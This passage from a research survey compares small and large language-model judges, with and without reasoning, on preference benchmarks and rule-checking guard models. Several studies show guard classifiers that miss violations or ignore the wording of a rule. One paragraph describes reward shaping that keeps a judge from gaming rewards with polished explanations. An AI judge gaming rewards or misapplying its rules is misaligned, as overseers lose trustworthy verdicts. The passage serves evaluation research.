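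Guessing that view resembles a theory-of-mind test, which asks what other people think or want. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts on one such test and worse on another, with mixed results on a third. Reasoning will probably close little of the gap on this job. A small judge that initially favours B for its two equal paragraphs could write a fluent argument for B, just as gpt-oss-20b reasoned its way to 2005. If the townspeople added a sentence saying that a false claim never counts as a side, the judge could replace much of the weighing with checking that condition, and reasoning should help again.

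## The same judge with and without reasoning

If reasoning helps mainly with checking, a small judge should gain most from it on comparisons that contain something to check. The simplest test is to run one hybrid model on the same pairs with reasoning on and then off. The model's size and stored knowledge stay constant, so any difference in accuracy must come from the reasoning or something else that changed with it.

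Comparisons of the same judge with and without reasoning usually change something else too. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* used the same prompt in both modes but different randomness settings, following the developer's recommendations. *Reasoning Is Not Free* kept the randomness fixed, but in the non-reasoning mode it prompted the judge to give a short explanation before the verdict. The judge therefore still reasoned briefly in that mode, which probably makes the measured benefit of reasoning smaller.

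Most of these experiments use Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba that starts at 0.6 billion parameters (0.6B). Three public benchmarks supply many of the comparisons, each with a label for the better response:

- RewardBench has 2,985 pairs on chat, safety, mathematics and code.
- RewardBench 2 covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic, and its usual format asks for the best of four responses.
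- JudgeBench has 620 pairs on contest programming, competition mathematics, reasoning and college-level knowledge, and in each pair only one response is correct.

### Gains at three sizes

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested Qwen3 at 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B on RewardBench, showing each pair of responses in both orders. RewardBench separates ordinary chat from hard chat. Most of the hard pairs come from the test by Zeng and colleagues, in which the wrong responses are deliberately attractive. The table gives accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

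| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 64.0% → 83.0% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 47.8% → 48.1% | 51.5% → 70.3% |
| 1.7B | 86.5% → 93.0% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 65.8% → 86.9% |
| 4B | 95.1% → 96.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

Averaged over the four categories, reasoning added about 10 points at every size. Taking the 4B model without reasoning as the large judge, reasoning closed 0.37 of the gap for the 0.6B judge and 0.90 for the 1.7B judge. The 1.7B judge's figure varied widely by category, from 1.9 on mathematics and code and 1.0 on hard chat to 0.01 on safety. On mathematics and code, the 1.7B judge with reasoning beat the 4B judge without it. When both reasoned, the 4B judge led by 9 points on mathematics and code and by nearly 19 on hard chat.

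Even with reasoning, the smallest judge stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety, worse than guessing. One cause is that it often failed to give a verdict in the required format. With reasoning on, it did so in 7% of hard chat cases and 14% of mathematics and code cases. The researchers concluded that a model needs a minimum level of capability to judge difficult comparisons reliably.

Reasoning can also turn a right verdict into a wrong one. On hard chat, it corrected 22.5% of the 4B judge's verdicts and turned 4.0% from right to wrong. On ordinary chat it corrected 2.7% and turned 1.8% wrong, so a developer would gain very little by switching it on. The gain also varied by task in 23 other languages, where reasoning raised the same judge's average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%. Accuracy rose 20 points on mathematics and code, 4 on safety and not at all on ordinary chat.

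### Cheaper aids for the judge that does not reason

The same researchers tried to help the non-reasoning judge in other ways. They measured compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations the model performs. These are the 4B judge's averages over the four categories.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 79.1% | 1.0× |
| Several verdicts, combined | 80.0% | 3.0× |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 83.6% | 8.2× |
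| A written rubric for the category | 84.0% | 1.3× |
| A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 1.4× |
| Reasoning | 89.7% | 1.8× |

Combining several quick verdicts barely helped, which suggests that most of the judge's errors were systematic. The compute figure for reference answers almost certainly omits the compute Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write them, since Anthropic does not publish the model's size.

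Safety was the exception to the ranking. The rubric raised the 4B judge from 84.2% to 95.3%, while reasoning raised it only to 87.7%. The 1.7B judge reached 84.5% with the rubric and 71.7% with reasoning. The rubric described what a proper refusal contains and penalised both hedging and refusals of harmless requests. It didn't help the 0.6B judge, which fell from 47.8% to 44.0%. The researchers tested the aids only on judges that were not reasoning, so their results don't show how well a rubric and reasoning would work together.

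### Where the gains concentrate

*Reasoning Is Not Free* extended the comparison to 8B judges and to all three benchmarks. The gains were largest in mathematics and code, where they also took the least extra computation for their size. Judgments on safety and knowledge improved little and sometimes got worse. The weak result on knowledge is what we would expect from the limit Zhao and colleagues describe.

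The researchers also read individual cases and found three patterns:

- Reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something, such as the intermediate steps of a proof or whether a program is consistent with itself.
- It made no difference when the better response was apparent from surface cues, as in short factual questions.
- It did harm when the judge widened the evaluation and brought in considerations that did not matter.

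The prompt may have encouraged the third pattern. It listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, and a judge that writes at length can find a difference on each. In the Mill Street case, such a judge might catch the false ambulance claim but decide that Response B's greater depth outweighs it.

These findings led the team to build a router, a small model that decides which pairs are worth the cost of reasoning.

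### Judges that already have the answer

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found a different pattern in mathematics. The study tested 16 open judges of 0.6B to 14B parameters on eight question sets covering mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge had to say whether answers from two other models were correct. It saw the question, the answer and a reference, which was a full worked solution for the three mathematics sets and only the correct answer for the rest. A program determined the correct verdicts by comparing each final answer with the official one.

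Each judge gave 64,824 verdicts per setting. It had 10 tokens per verdict in the quick setting, enough for one word, and 8,192 in the reasoned setting. Three judges always reason and would have used up the 10 tokens before reaching a verdict, so the comparison covers the other 13.

Reasoning before the verdict made 8 of the 13 judges less accurate on mathematics, and 8 of the 13 more accurate on general reasoning. It raised the 4B Qwen3 judge's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, but lowered it from 97.7% to 91.6% on GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems.

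The Qwen3 judges range from 0.6B to 14B, so their scores can be used to calculate directly how much of the gap between a small judge and a large one is closed by reasoning. The large judge here is the 14B model giving quick verdicts, which scored 89.51%.

| Qwen3 judge | Quick verdict | Reasoned verdict | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 67.92% | 76.37% | 8.45 ÷ 21.59 = 0.39 |
| 1.7B | 84.11% | 85.96% | 1.85 ÷ 5.40 = 0.34 |
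| 4B | 87.56% | 87.81% | 0.25 ÷ 1.95 = 0.13 |
| 8B | 88.96% | 87.43% | Negative |

On these figures, reasoning never closed as much as half the gap. The 4B judge gained a quarter of a point, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The 8B and 14B judges got worse when they reasoned, with the 14B judge falling to 87.93%.

The ratios depend heavily on the mix of questions. The published averages appear to pool all the verdicts, which gives large question sets more weight, although the table's caption describes a plain mean over the eight sets. Counting each set equally changes the ratios to 0.34 for the 0.6B judge, 0.47 for 1.7B and 0.88 for 4B, while the 8B judge still loses accuracy when it reasons. The 4B ratio changes so much because reasoning raised that judge's accuracy by 23 points on one set and lowered it by 6 on another. On the three general reasoning sets, the 4B judge averaged 86.5%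 with reasoning and the 14B judge averaged 85.8% without it, so reasoning closed the whole gap. On the three mathematics sets, the two judges were already about equal without reasoning, at 96.6% for 4B and 96.4% for 14B.

### A 4B judge against GPT-5.6

The closest match between a small reasoning judge and a much stronger model comes from *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026). The study is mainly about decision models, which return a probability for a fixed question without writing any text. As a control, Subramanian ran Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model than those above, with and without reasoning, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Without reasoning, the judges output only a verdict and a probability. LLMBar in the table is the test by Zeng and colleagues.

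| Benchmark | 4B direct | 4B reasoning | GPT-5.6 direct | GPT-5.6 reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (350 pairs) | 65.6% | 84.0% | 84.4% | 93.1% |
| LLMBar (419 pairs) | 67.3% | 84.7% | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| RewardBench 2 (300 prompts) | 72.3% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 87.8% |

The gap closed is 0.98 on JudgeBench, 0.85 on LLMBar and 1.22 on RewardBench 2. By this measure, a 4B judge that reasons is a fair substitute for GPT-5.6 giving direct verdicts, at least on questions of this kind. GPT-5.6 with reasoning was 9 points ahead on JudgeBench, so the 4B judge can't replace it.

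These figures come from a single run on 350 pairs, which leaves a standard error of about two points. The reasoning judge saw each pair in only one order, while the direct figures are averages over both orders. Its reasoning was limited to about 4,000 tokens, and the program cut it short and forced an answer for 26–63% of verdicts. A higher limit might have raised its accuracy, though the judge already took a median of 117 seconds per verdict. The small judge caught up with a stronger model, but the comparison can't show how much size the reasoning replaced, because OpenAI does not publish the size of GPT-5.6 and the service's responses did not identify the version used.

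The size of the gain on JudgeBench is surprising because half the full benchmark is knowledge questions, on which *Reasoning Is Not Free* found little benefit. If Subramanian's 350 pairs have a similar mix and the knowledge pairs gained nothing, accuracy on the rest must have risen by about 37 points. More likely, the newer model gained on knowledge too. The different "off" conditions may also contribute, since Subramanian's judge had to answer without any explanation.

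### Why the studies disagree on mathematics

Reasoning added about 20 points on mathematics and code in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, but it lowered most judges' accuracy on mathematics in *SLMJURY*. The most likely reason is that the *SLMJURY* judges had a reference answer. A judge without one has to work out the solution itself, which a small model can't do in a single pass. The *SLMJURY* judges only had to check whether two final answers matched, and most of those of 4B and above were already right more than 90% of the time on the mathematics sets without reasoning, so reasoning could add little and had plenty of room to do harm.

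Reasoning and a reference answer seem to help a judge in much the same way, by giving it something to compare the responses with. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, a reference answer raised the non-reasoning 4B judge's accuracy on mathematics and code from 77.1% to 85.7%, nearly half the gain from reasoning. Subramanian gave a 4B decision model a short reference answer from GPT-5.6, and its accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 66.6% to 88.0% without any reasoning, statistically indistinguishable from that of the 4B judge that reasoned.

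Laddha and colleagues examined how reasoning hurt Qwen2.5-3B, the judge it hurt most on mathematics. The errors clustered on answers with partly correct working and a wrong final result. The judge followed the plausible steps and agreed with them, even though its prompt contained the correct answer.

They conclude that the type of task decides whether reasoning helps, regardless of the judge's capability. Their Qwen3 results suggest that size matters as well. Even with the reference, the 0.6B and 1.7B judges did better with reasoning on all three mathematics sets, while the 4B, 8B and 14B judges did worse on all three. Matching a long worked solution to an unfamiliar one may be hard enough for a very small model that the extra steps help.

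The form of the verdict differs too. A judge choosing between two responses can solve the problem and pick the response that agrees with its solution, or at least notice where the responses diverge. The judges in *SLMJURY* saw one answer at a time and could compare it only with the reference. They were told to look only at the final answer in the quick prompt, but to work step by step in the reasoned prompt. Some of the harm could therefore come from the instruction to examine the working.

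Token budgets are harder to compare because Laddha and colleagues tested only 10 and 8,192 tokens. Their results can't show whether a few hundred tokens would have kept the gains on general reasoning without the losses on mathematics. The output was also deterministic in the quick setting, whereas the Qwen3 judges used random sampling when reasoning.

A feedback model in a Constitutional AI pipeline normally has no reference answer, so the studies without one are a better guide to its performance. The Mill Street judge is in between, because it can check the ambulance claim against the council's report but has no reference for how much space the opponents deserve.

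### Steadier verdicts

A judge can be accurate on average and still change its verdict for irrelevant reasons. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* altered 1,000 RewardBench pairs in ways that should not affect the verdict and counted how often the 4B judge kept the same one.

| Change to the pair | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the responses | 83.4% | 91.3% |
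| Add that 90% of people prefer one response | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Name the author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Attach a demographic group to one response | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Add an irrelevant fact about one response's author | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Lengthen the worse response | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Most of the improvement in the first row came from mathematics and code, where consistency rose from 76.4% to 96.4%. On ordinary chat it stayed at 95.3%. On hard chat it rose from 72.8% to 80.0%, so the reasoning judge still reversed its verdict on one pair in five when the order changed. When the author was named, the reasoning judge was slightly less consistent on hard chat than the judge without reasoning.

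*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* measured consistency without human labels, in a test called SAGE. For each of 650 questions, a judge compares six answers in all 15 possible pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. One score is the share of pairs on which the judge's preference changes when the order is swapped. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to form a consistent ranking. In the harder version of the test, a single model wrote all six answers. This resembles reinforcement learning, where the judge has to choose between similar responses from the model being trained. Across the thirteen main judges, inconsistency was about three times as high in the harder version as in the easier one, and even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts in nearly a quarter of the harder cases.

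Deeper reasoning helped only slightly. Having the judge first write its own rubric for the question worked better, cutting inconsistent pairs by 16.1% and ranking violations by 11.0%. The researchers attribute much of the inconsistency to judges applying different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. A rubric keeps the criteria fixed, whereas a judge reasoning freely can choose new ones each time. Consistency is a limited measure because a judge that always preferred the longer answer would score well, but SAGE scores did closely track accuracy on LLMBar and RewardBench 2.

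Reasoning may also make a judge more sensitive to how the prompt describes its role. Laddha and colleagues gave five judges system prompts with six personas, such as a strict or a lenient grader, while the correct verdicts stayed the same. Accuracy varied more across personas with reasoning than without it for three of the judges, and less for the other two. In the worst case, telling the 3.8B Phi-4-mini to be strict reduced its accuracy with reasoning from 87.6% to 75.7%, because its reasoning led it to abandon correct verdicts. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell by only about one point. This matters for AI feedback because a principle is also an instruction about how to judge, and a small judge that reasons might over-apply it.

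### No test of a value-laden principle

None of these comparisons tested whether reasoning helps a judge apply a principle that expresses a value, such as balance, the way the people who wrote the principle would. JudgeBench, the eight question sets in *SLMJURY*, and much of RewardBench have right answers that do not depend on anyone's values. The prompts in *Reasoning Is Not Free* listed the same general qualities for every pair.

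*SLMJURY* includes a small test of open-ended quality, in which judges rated summaries that people had also rated and conversations that two much larger models had also rated. Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14B model trained to reason, agreed with the larger models much more than the ordinary Phi-4 did, with a rank correlation of 0.57 against 0.21, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It agreed slightly less with people, at 0.48 against 0.52. The two sets of ratings cover different material, and there were only 80 conversations, so the contrast is suggestive at most. It is still a reason to be cautious about treating agreement with a larger model as a sign of better judgement.

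Safety comes closest to a value-laden principle, because someone has to decide which requests a model should refuse and how. On the safety pairs, reasoning made no difference for the 1.7B judge, while the written rubric added 13 points. The judge may have been able to apply the criteria all along but needed them spelled out.

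## Judging against explicit rules

Many companies already write rules of this kind for their chatbots. For example, an airline may forbid its chatbot to promise refunds, since a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake. A judge, usually called a guard model in this setting, checks each conversation against the company's rules.

Judging a text against explicit rules is similar to applying a principle, because the judge must decide whether the text obeys an instruction written in ordinary language. Unlike in AI feedback, the judge usually passes or fails a single text instead of choosing between two responses.

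Most studies of these judges report an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the judge's violation verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of real violations that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A judge with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 72%. F1 does not count the compliant texts a judge correctly passes, so F1 scores and accuracies are not interchangeable.

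### One rule at a time

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) built DynaBench, a large dataset for this task. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 rule sets. Language models then wrote dialogues in which a chatbot kept or broke the rules. For the test set, people planned 543 more dialogues, using rules that do not appear in the training data. The median rule set in the test has 10 rules and the largest has 91.

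In one test dialogue, a gym's chatbot must not reveal members' appointment times, and it refuses to answer a direct question about one member. The user then asks for slots before noon if that member trains on 15 August, and after noon otherwise. The chatbot offers 9am and 10am, which reveals that the member trains that day. To catch this, a judge has to connect the condition in the user's message with the times in the reply.

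The team wanted dialogues that existing models would find hard to judge, which meant those models could not label them reliably either. They therefore had GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, check each dialogue against one rule at a time, since general-purpose models judge best that way. A dialogue counted as a violation if it broke any rule. Human annotators reviewed 743 of the training dialogues, deliberately including more of the hard ones, and agreed with 92.6% of the labels. The judges being tested instead received the whole rule set at once and had to combine the checks themselves.

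Untrained Qwen3 judges became less accurate as the number of rules increased. Accuracy fell below 50% at about 28 rules for the 1.7B and 4B judges and 31 for the 8B judge. After training on DynaBench, the 4B and 8B judges handled all 91 rules.

A Constitutional AI pipeline already gives its judge one principle at a time. The DynaBench labels suggest that this suits a small judge, which would probably do worse with 75 principles in its prompt. But checking rules separately works for DynaBench because one broken rule is enough to decide the verdict, and a constitution has no equivalent method for combining its principles.

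Splitting also has drawbacks. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of single-rule checks, and its errors are independent. It will fail about 18% of fully compliant responses under ten rules, and about 84% under 91. The judge also can't use one principle to interpret another. In the Mill Street case, a judge given only the balance principle lacks the constitution's principle against misinformation, which would strongly suggest that a false claim about ambulances should not count towards balance.

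Splitting does not help when a single rule is itself hard to judge. The trained 8B judge was wrong on 73.4% of the test cases designed around factual knowledge, 60.7% of those with multi-clause rules and 53.4% of those that required counting. One counting rule tells the chatbot to transfer a user who has said "representative" four times, but not before. The failures on factual knowledge are consistent with reasoning being unable to supply facts the judge lacks. Written reasoning should in theory help with clauses and counting, which can be worked through step by step, but the judge still failed more than half of those cases.

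### What reasoning adds to a trained judge

Hoover and colleagues trained their DynaGuard judges to give verdicts either directly or after reasoning. About a third of the training examples had written reasoning before the label, and the rest had only the label. A short stage of reinforcement learning followed. Averaged over DynaBench and six safety tests, the 8B judge had an F1 of 79.7% with reasoning and 78.4% without it. On DynaBench alone, the figures were 73.1% and 72.5%.

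Training made a much larger difference. Even when prompted to reason, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 60.7% on DynaBench, about 12 points below the trained judge's direct verdicts. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, scored 70.1% with the same prompt.

Reasoning may help a judge carry its training over to unfamiliar material. Training Qwen3-4B on labels alone raised its DynaBench score from 26.7% to 75.9%, and training that included reasoning raised it to 75.4%. On WildGuard, a safety test unlike the training data, the judge trained on labels alone scored 53.2% and the one trained with reasoning scored 68.0%, although the latter also had extra reinforcement learning. Reasoning can also lower scores on unfamiliar material. GuardReasoner, an 8B judge trained to reason about fixed safety categories, scored 51.1% on DynaBench with direct verdicts and only 22.0% with reasoning.

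A newer system, AdaGuard, also shows small average gains. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to check a user's message against a list of rules and give a verdict on each rule. The judge can reason about every rule, none, or only those it predicts will be difficult. The table shows results on rule categories held out of training for a judge built on Gemma4-E4B, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters.

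| Mode | F1 | Average time | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 86.6% | 2.6 s | 116 |
| Reasoning on every rule | 88.2% | 11.6 s | 1,069 |
| Judge decides rule by rule | 88.2% | 7.5 s | 669 |

The much larger Gemma-4-26B, with no training for the task, scored 88.8% when asked only for verdicts. Reasoning therefore closed 1.6 points of the 2.2-point gap between the two models, but the scores are so close that this ratio means little. The test and training data came from the same synthetic process, and the researchers would like to see a test on rules from real deployments.

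Reasoning had a small effect on average but a larger one on hard cases. Kazemi Rad and colleagues classed each pairing of a message and a rule as easy or hard by how much three models agreed on the verdict. Reasoning made little difference on easy pairings. On hard ones, it raised the Gemma judge's F1 by 7 to 9 points in the earlier stages of training, and that of a 4B judge based on Nvidia's Nemotron from 21.8% to a still poor 44.9% after full training.

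Reasoning also made many correct verdicts wrong. During training, the system compared each reasoned verdict with one that the same judge gave without reasoning. By the end, when the Gemma judge chose to reason, its reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of cases and reversed a right one in about 17%. For the Nemotron judge, the figures were 20% and 18%. Some of these changes are probably random variation between two samples from the same model, but they show that a modest average gain can hide many changed verdicts.

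During training, a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, also graded each piece of reasoning from 1 to 5, and the grade scaled the reward for the verdict. Excellent reasoning raised the reward for a correct verdict by up to 50%, and very poor reasoning cut it by up to half. Poor reasoning increased the penalty for a wrong verdict, but good reasoning did not reduce it. Good reasoning earned no bonus when the direct verdict was already right, so that the judge could not collect extra reward by writing polished explanations of easy cases.

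Adding the quality score raised rule-by-rule F1 from 78.1% to 80.0%. The judge also reasoned on 37% of rules instead of 25%, so the improvement could come from more reasoning, better reasoning, or both. Versions that had drifted into reasoning about nearly every rule also scored about 80%. The judge with the quality score matched them with about a third of the reasoning.

Longer reasoning did not help either. The same researchers ran gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI judge, at three levels of reasoning effort. Its F1 on the unseen rules was 86.7% at low effort, 86.6% at medium and 77.7% at high. Its average output grew from about 200 tokens at low effort to 1,600 at high. High effort also gave the lowest score on all five safety tests. DynaGuard-8B scored 79.6% on the unseen rules without reasoning and 79.4% with it, a near-zero gap like the one on DynaBench.

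### What training adds

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2026) shows how well a small judge can do without reasoning. Wen, Mo and colleagues trained the judge, PolicyGuard-4B, on labels alone. Each of the roughly 60,000 items in their benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, pairs a log of a software agent's actions on websites with one rule, such as a ban on clicking "Delete" without confirming first. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, produced most of the labels by following examples that people had labelled.

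Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 69.0% to 90.1%. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, scored 89.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 90.5%. Training closed 21.1 of the 21.5 points between Qwen3-4B and the 70B model, a gap-closed ratio of 0.98. The small judge took 22.5 milliseconds per verdict, compared with 305 for the 70B model.

The comparison favours the trained judge, because it learned from the same kind of labels that the test used. When people relabelled 287 pairs, they agreed with 89.8% of the original labels. Some of the larger models' apparent errors may therefore be correct answers, while the trained judge could have picked up the labeller's habits. But it did more than memorise the websites. Wen and colleagues retrained it five times, each time leaving out one kind of site, and it averaged 90.8% on the missing kind and 93.3% on the others.

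Most of the judge's remaining errors were missed violations. Many involved cumulative limits, such as a cap on total spending that no single purchase exceeds. A judge could check these limits by writing a running total, but the researchers did not test a version that reasons before giving a verdict.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which have 20 and 120 billion parameters, take the other approach. They reason about rules that a developer supplies at run time, so the developer can revise the rules without retraining the model. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as an open version of OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, whose training began by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts.

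OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results on an internal test in which a model must apply several rule sets at once. An answer counts as correct only if it is right on every rule set.

| Model | Before task training | After task training |
|---|---|---|
| 20B | 32.1% | 43.6% |
| 120B | 32.5% | 46.3% |

The models already reasoned before the training and still reason after it, so the training probably accounts for most of the 11 to 14 point gain. Size mattered much less, as the 120B model was only 0.4 points ahead of the smaller one before training and 2.7 points ahead after it. The small trained model also slightly outscored OpenAI's much stronger gpt-5-thinking, which reached 43.2%. Safety Reasoner reached 52.2%.

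OpenAI wrote the internal test and trained the models for this kind of work, which probably helped their scores. Even the best model on that test got at least one rule set wrong in nearly half the cases. On ToxicChat, a public test, gpt-5-thinking scored an F1 of 81.0% and the 20B safeguard model scored 79.9%, up from 75.9% before training.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning takes too much time and computation to run on everything a platform hosts. With its internal tool, the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what the reasoning model reviews, but safety reasoning still used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. OpenAI also warns that the chain of thought can contain invented content, including misstatements of the rules.

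A traditional classifier learns the rules only from labelled examples, so changing the rules requires new examples and retraining. OpenAI therefore recommends reasoning when rules change quickly, the subject is highly nuanced, or labelled examples are scarce. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) describes ready-made rule sets on teenagers' safety, released in March 2026, which developers can give to the model as prompts.

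Training a small judge on labels also requires a better judge to provide them. Hoover and colleagues got their labels from GPT-4o, Wen and colleagues from gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI from human experts. The small judge can then take over, as long as the new cases resemble the ones it was trained on.

### Whether the verdict follows the rule

A judge could be accurate without applying the rule, by recognising what violations tend to look like, because most conversations in which a chatbot breaks a privacy rule look bad under any privacy rule. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* by changing the rule and keeping the case the same.

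Each of the 200 sets contains two rules and two scenarios, and swapping the rule reverses the right answer. In one set, the first rule lets a bank apply simplified checks to a dormant personal account below $1,000 and to a dormant institutional account below $5,000. The second rule swaps the two limits. Applying simplified checks to a dormant personal account holding $2,500 therefore violates the first rule but complies with the second. The right answer can't be inferred from the rule or the scenario alone, and a program determines it by comparing the numbers.

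The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen violation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen compliant case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.507 when it had to answer in a single token and 0.849 when it reasoned first. It got all four combinations right in 74.4% of sets with reasoning and in none without it. Because of cost, the researchers ran the reasoning version on only 40 sets, with one prompt, and present it only as proof that the task is solvable. The gain is still far larger than any from reasoning in DynaGuard or AdaGuard.

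Latent Policy Guard, a 4B judge that other researchers had trained to apply whatever rules it is given, scored only 0.535. Sadhu and colleagues then gave it 200 violations, each with a list containing the broken rule and several irrelevant ones, and it flagged 182. The table shows how often its verdict changed when they altered the list, and how often it should have changed.

| Change to the list of rules | Verdicts that changed | Verdicts that should change |
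|---|---|---|
| Remove the broken rule | 44.5% | 100% |
| Replace it with a rule that permits the conduct | 7.1% | 100% |
| Shuffle the order | 7.5% | 0% |
| Add irrelevant rules | 2.7% | 0% |

Shuffling or lengthening the list of rules rarely changed the judge's verdict, so it was not simply erratic. It also correctly identified the position of the broken rule in 91–95% of cases. But its verdicts mostly did not depend on what that rule permitted or forbade.

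Sadhu and colleagues also report an earlier test in which the developers of Latent Policy Guard removed the violated rule from the policy given to two other judges, DynaGuard-8B and Qwen3-4B. Each judge changed its verdict to "safe" in at most 64% of cases.

The audit also weakens the evidence from DynaBench. A simple word-counting program that learned from some of the test dialogues, without seeing the rules, separated violations from compliant cases in other test dialogues with an AUROC of 0.982. A judge may therefore need the rules less on this test than its designers intended, in which case reasoning about them would help less. However, a word-counting program that learned from DynaBench's training data did little better than guessing on the test, so this shortcut is unlikely to explain the trained judges' performance.

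Task-specific training has done more than reasoning to help small judges match larger ones when the rules are explicit and the new cases resemble the training data. The audit suggests that such training can leave a judge insensitive to the wording of the rule. The audit did not test DynaGuard, AdaGuard or PolicyGuard-4B on the bank-account problems, so they may do better than Latent Policy Guard.

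Sensitivity to wording matters more in AI feedback than in most moderation, because the principle changes from one comparison to the next. A developer could test for it in the Mill Street case by asking the judge to choose the response that gives less balanced information. If the judge still chooses B, its verdict does not depend on the principle.

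## Judging against open-ended principles

Passing this test shows that a judge's verdict depends on the principle, but the judge may still apply "balanced" differently from how the townspeople who wrote the principle meant it. Explicit rules leave little room for such differences, but an open-ended principle has several defensible readings, and informed people can disagree about which is right.

### Misapplying a principle and choosing a reading

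Suppose two judges both pick Response B in the Mill Street case. The first interprets balance as the townspeople do, as balance among true claims, but misapplies the principle because it misses that the ambulance claim is false. The second identifies the false claim but interprets balance as equal space for each side, so it applies the principle correctly under a reading the townspeople don't share.

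An accuracy score counts both verdicts as errors, but reasoning should correct only the misapplication. The judge that favours equal space has no evidence that the townspeople disagree, so its chain of thought would probably treat equal space as the plain meaning of the principle and then correctly show that B comes closer to it. The argument would look careful, so a reader could easily miss that the verdict depended on how the judge chose to interpret the principle.

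A developer can tell the two errors apart by adding the missing definition to the prompt and asking again. If the verdict changes, the judge had read the principle differently, and if it doesn't, the judge probably misapplied the principle.

Disagreement among people also limits what accuracy can measure. If 60% of the townspeople would choose A and 40% would choose B, a judge that chooses A agrees with a random townsperson 60% of the time. No judge can do better on that pair, however large it is or however long it reasons.

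### Vague wording with a settled meaning

Sometimes a principle is loosely worded, but someone has the authority to say what it means. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) studies such a case at Fujitsu's research company in India. Its system, which is unrelated to the PolicyGuard-4B judge of Wen and colleagues, checks non-disclosure agreements against a company's internal guidelines on acceptable contract terms. The researchers paired each of 95 guidelines with five contracts, and the company's legal team verified the right answer for all 475 pairs.

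GPT-4.1 first judged the pairs from the full guideline and contract. Its F1 for finding violations was 42.2% with direct verdicts, 42.4% with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, and 42.9% with each of two prompts that set out the steps of a legal argument. Accuracy fell slightly with all three reasoning prompts. The judge flagged so many acceptable clauses that its accuracy, about 76%, was lower than if it had passed everything. Malik and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was the lack of explicit conditions tying the guidelines' vague language to the text of a contract, rather than the form of the reasoning.

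They then had the judge answer directly, using reworded guidelines. A language model rewrote each guideline as a tighter rule that described the unacceptable effect of a clause and did not depend on the guideline's examples. The full system also broke each rule into yes/no questions, such as whether a contract requires written confirmation of an oral disclosure within ten days. The judge answered the questions, and a conventional program combined the answers into a verdict.

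| Set-up | Right in a single run | Right in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline as written | 76.1% | 69.1% |
| Plain-language summary | 81.4% | 76.1% |
| Tightened rule | 82.0% | 77.2% |
| Guideline and tightened rule | 84.4% | 79.3% |
| Full system | 93.4% | 92.1% |

The rewriting model worked from the company's guidelines, so the judge's prompt already contained much of the information needed for a better verdict. The gain seems to come from interpreting each guideline once and reusing the result, much as a fixed rubric helped judges in the SAGE consistency test.

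Rewriting the guidelines also helped more than using a larger model. Qwen3-8B reached an F1 of 61.6% with the full system, while GPT-4.1 reached 42.9% by reasoning over the original guidelines. A larger model still helped when the guidelines stayed vague. On a subset of 40 guidelines in their original wording, Anthropic's Claude Cowork assistant scored 65.4% with Opus 4.6 and 52.6% with the smaller Sonnet 4.6.

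These results are weak evidence about trained reasoning models, because GPT-4.1 reasoned only when the prompt told it to. They also depend on the company having a settled position that its lawyers could confirm. When a town disagrees about what balance means, nobody can confirm a settled position, and tightening the rule would only write one side's reading into it.

### Learning a reading from human ratings

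No authority can settle the merits of a philosophical argument, but experts can still rate them. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a research post, used a dataset of critiques of arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy, with an expert's rating of each critique's quality. The judges rated the same critiques and were scored by a ranking error, which rises when a judge puts two critiques in the opposite order from the experts.

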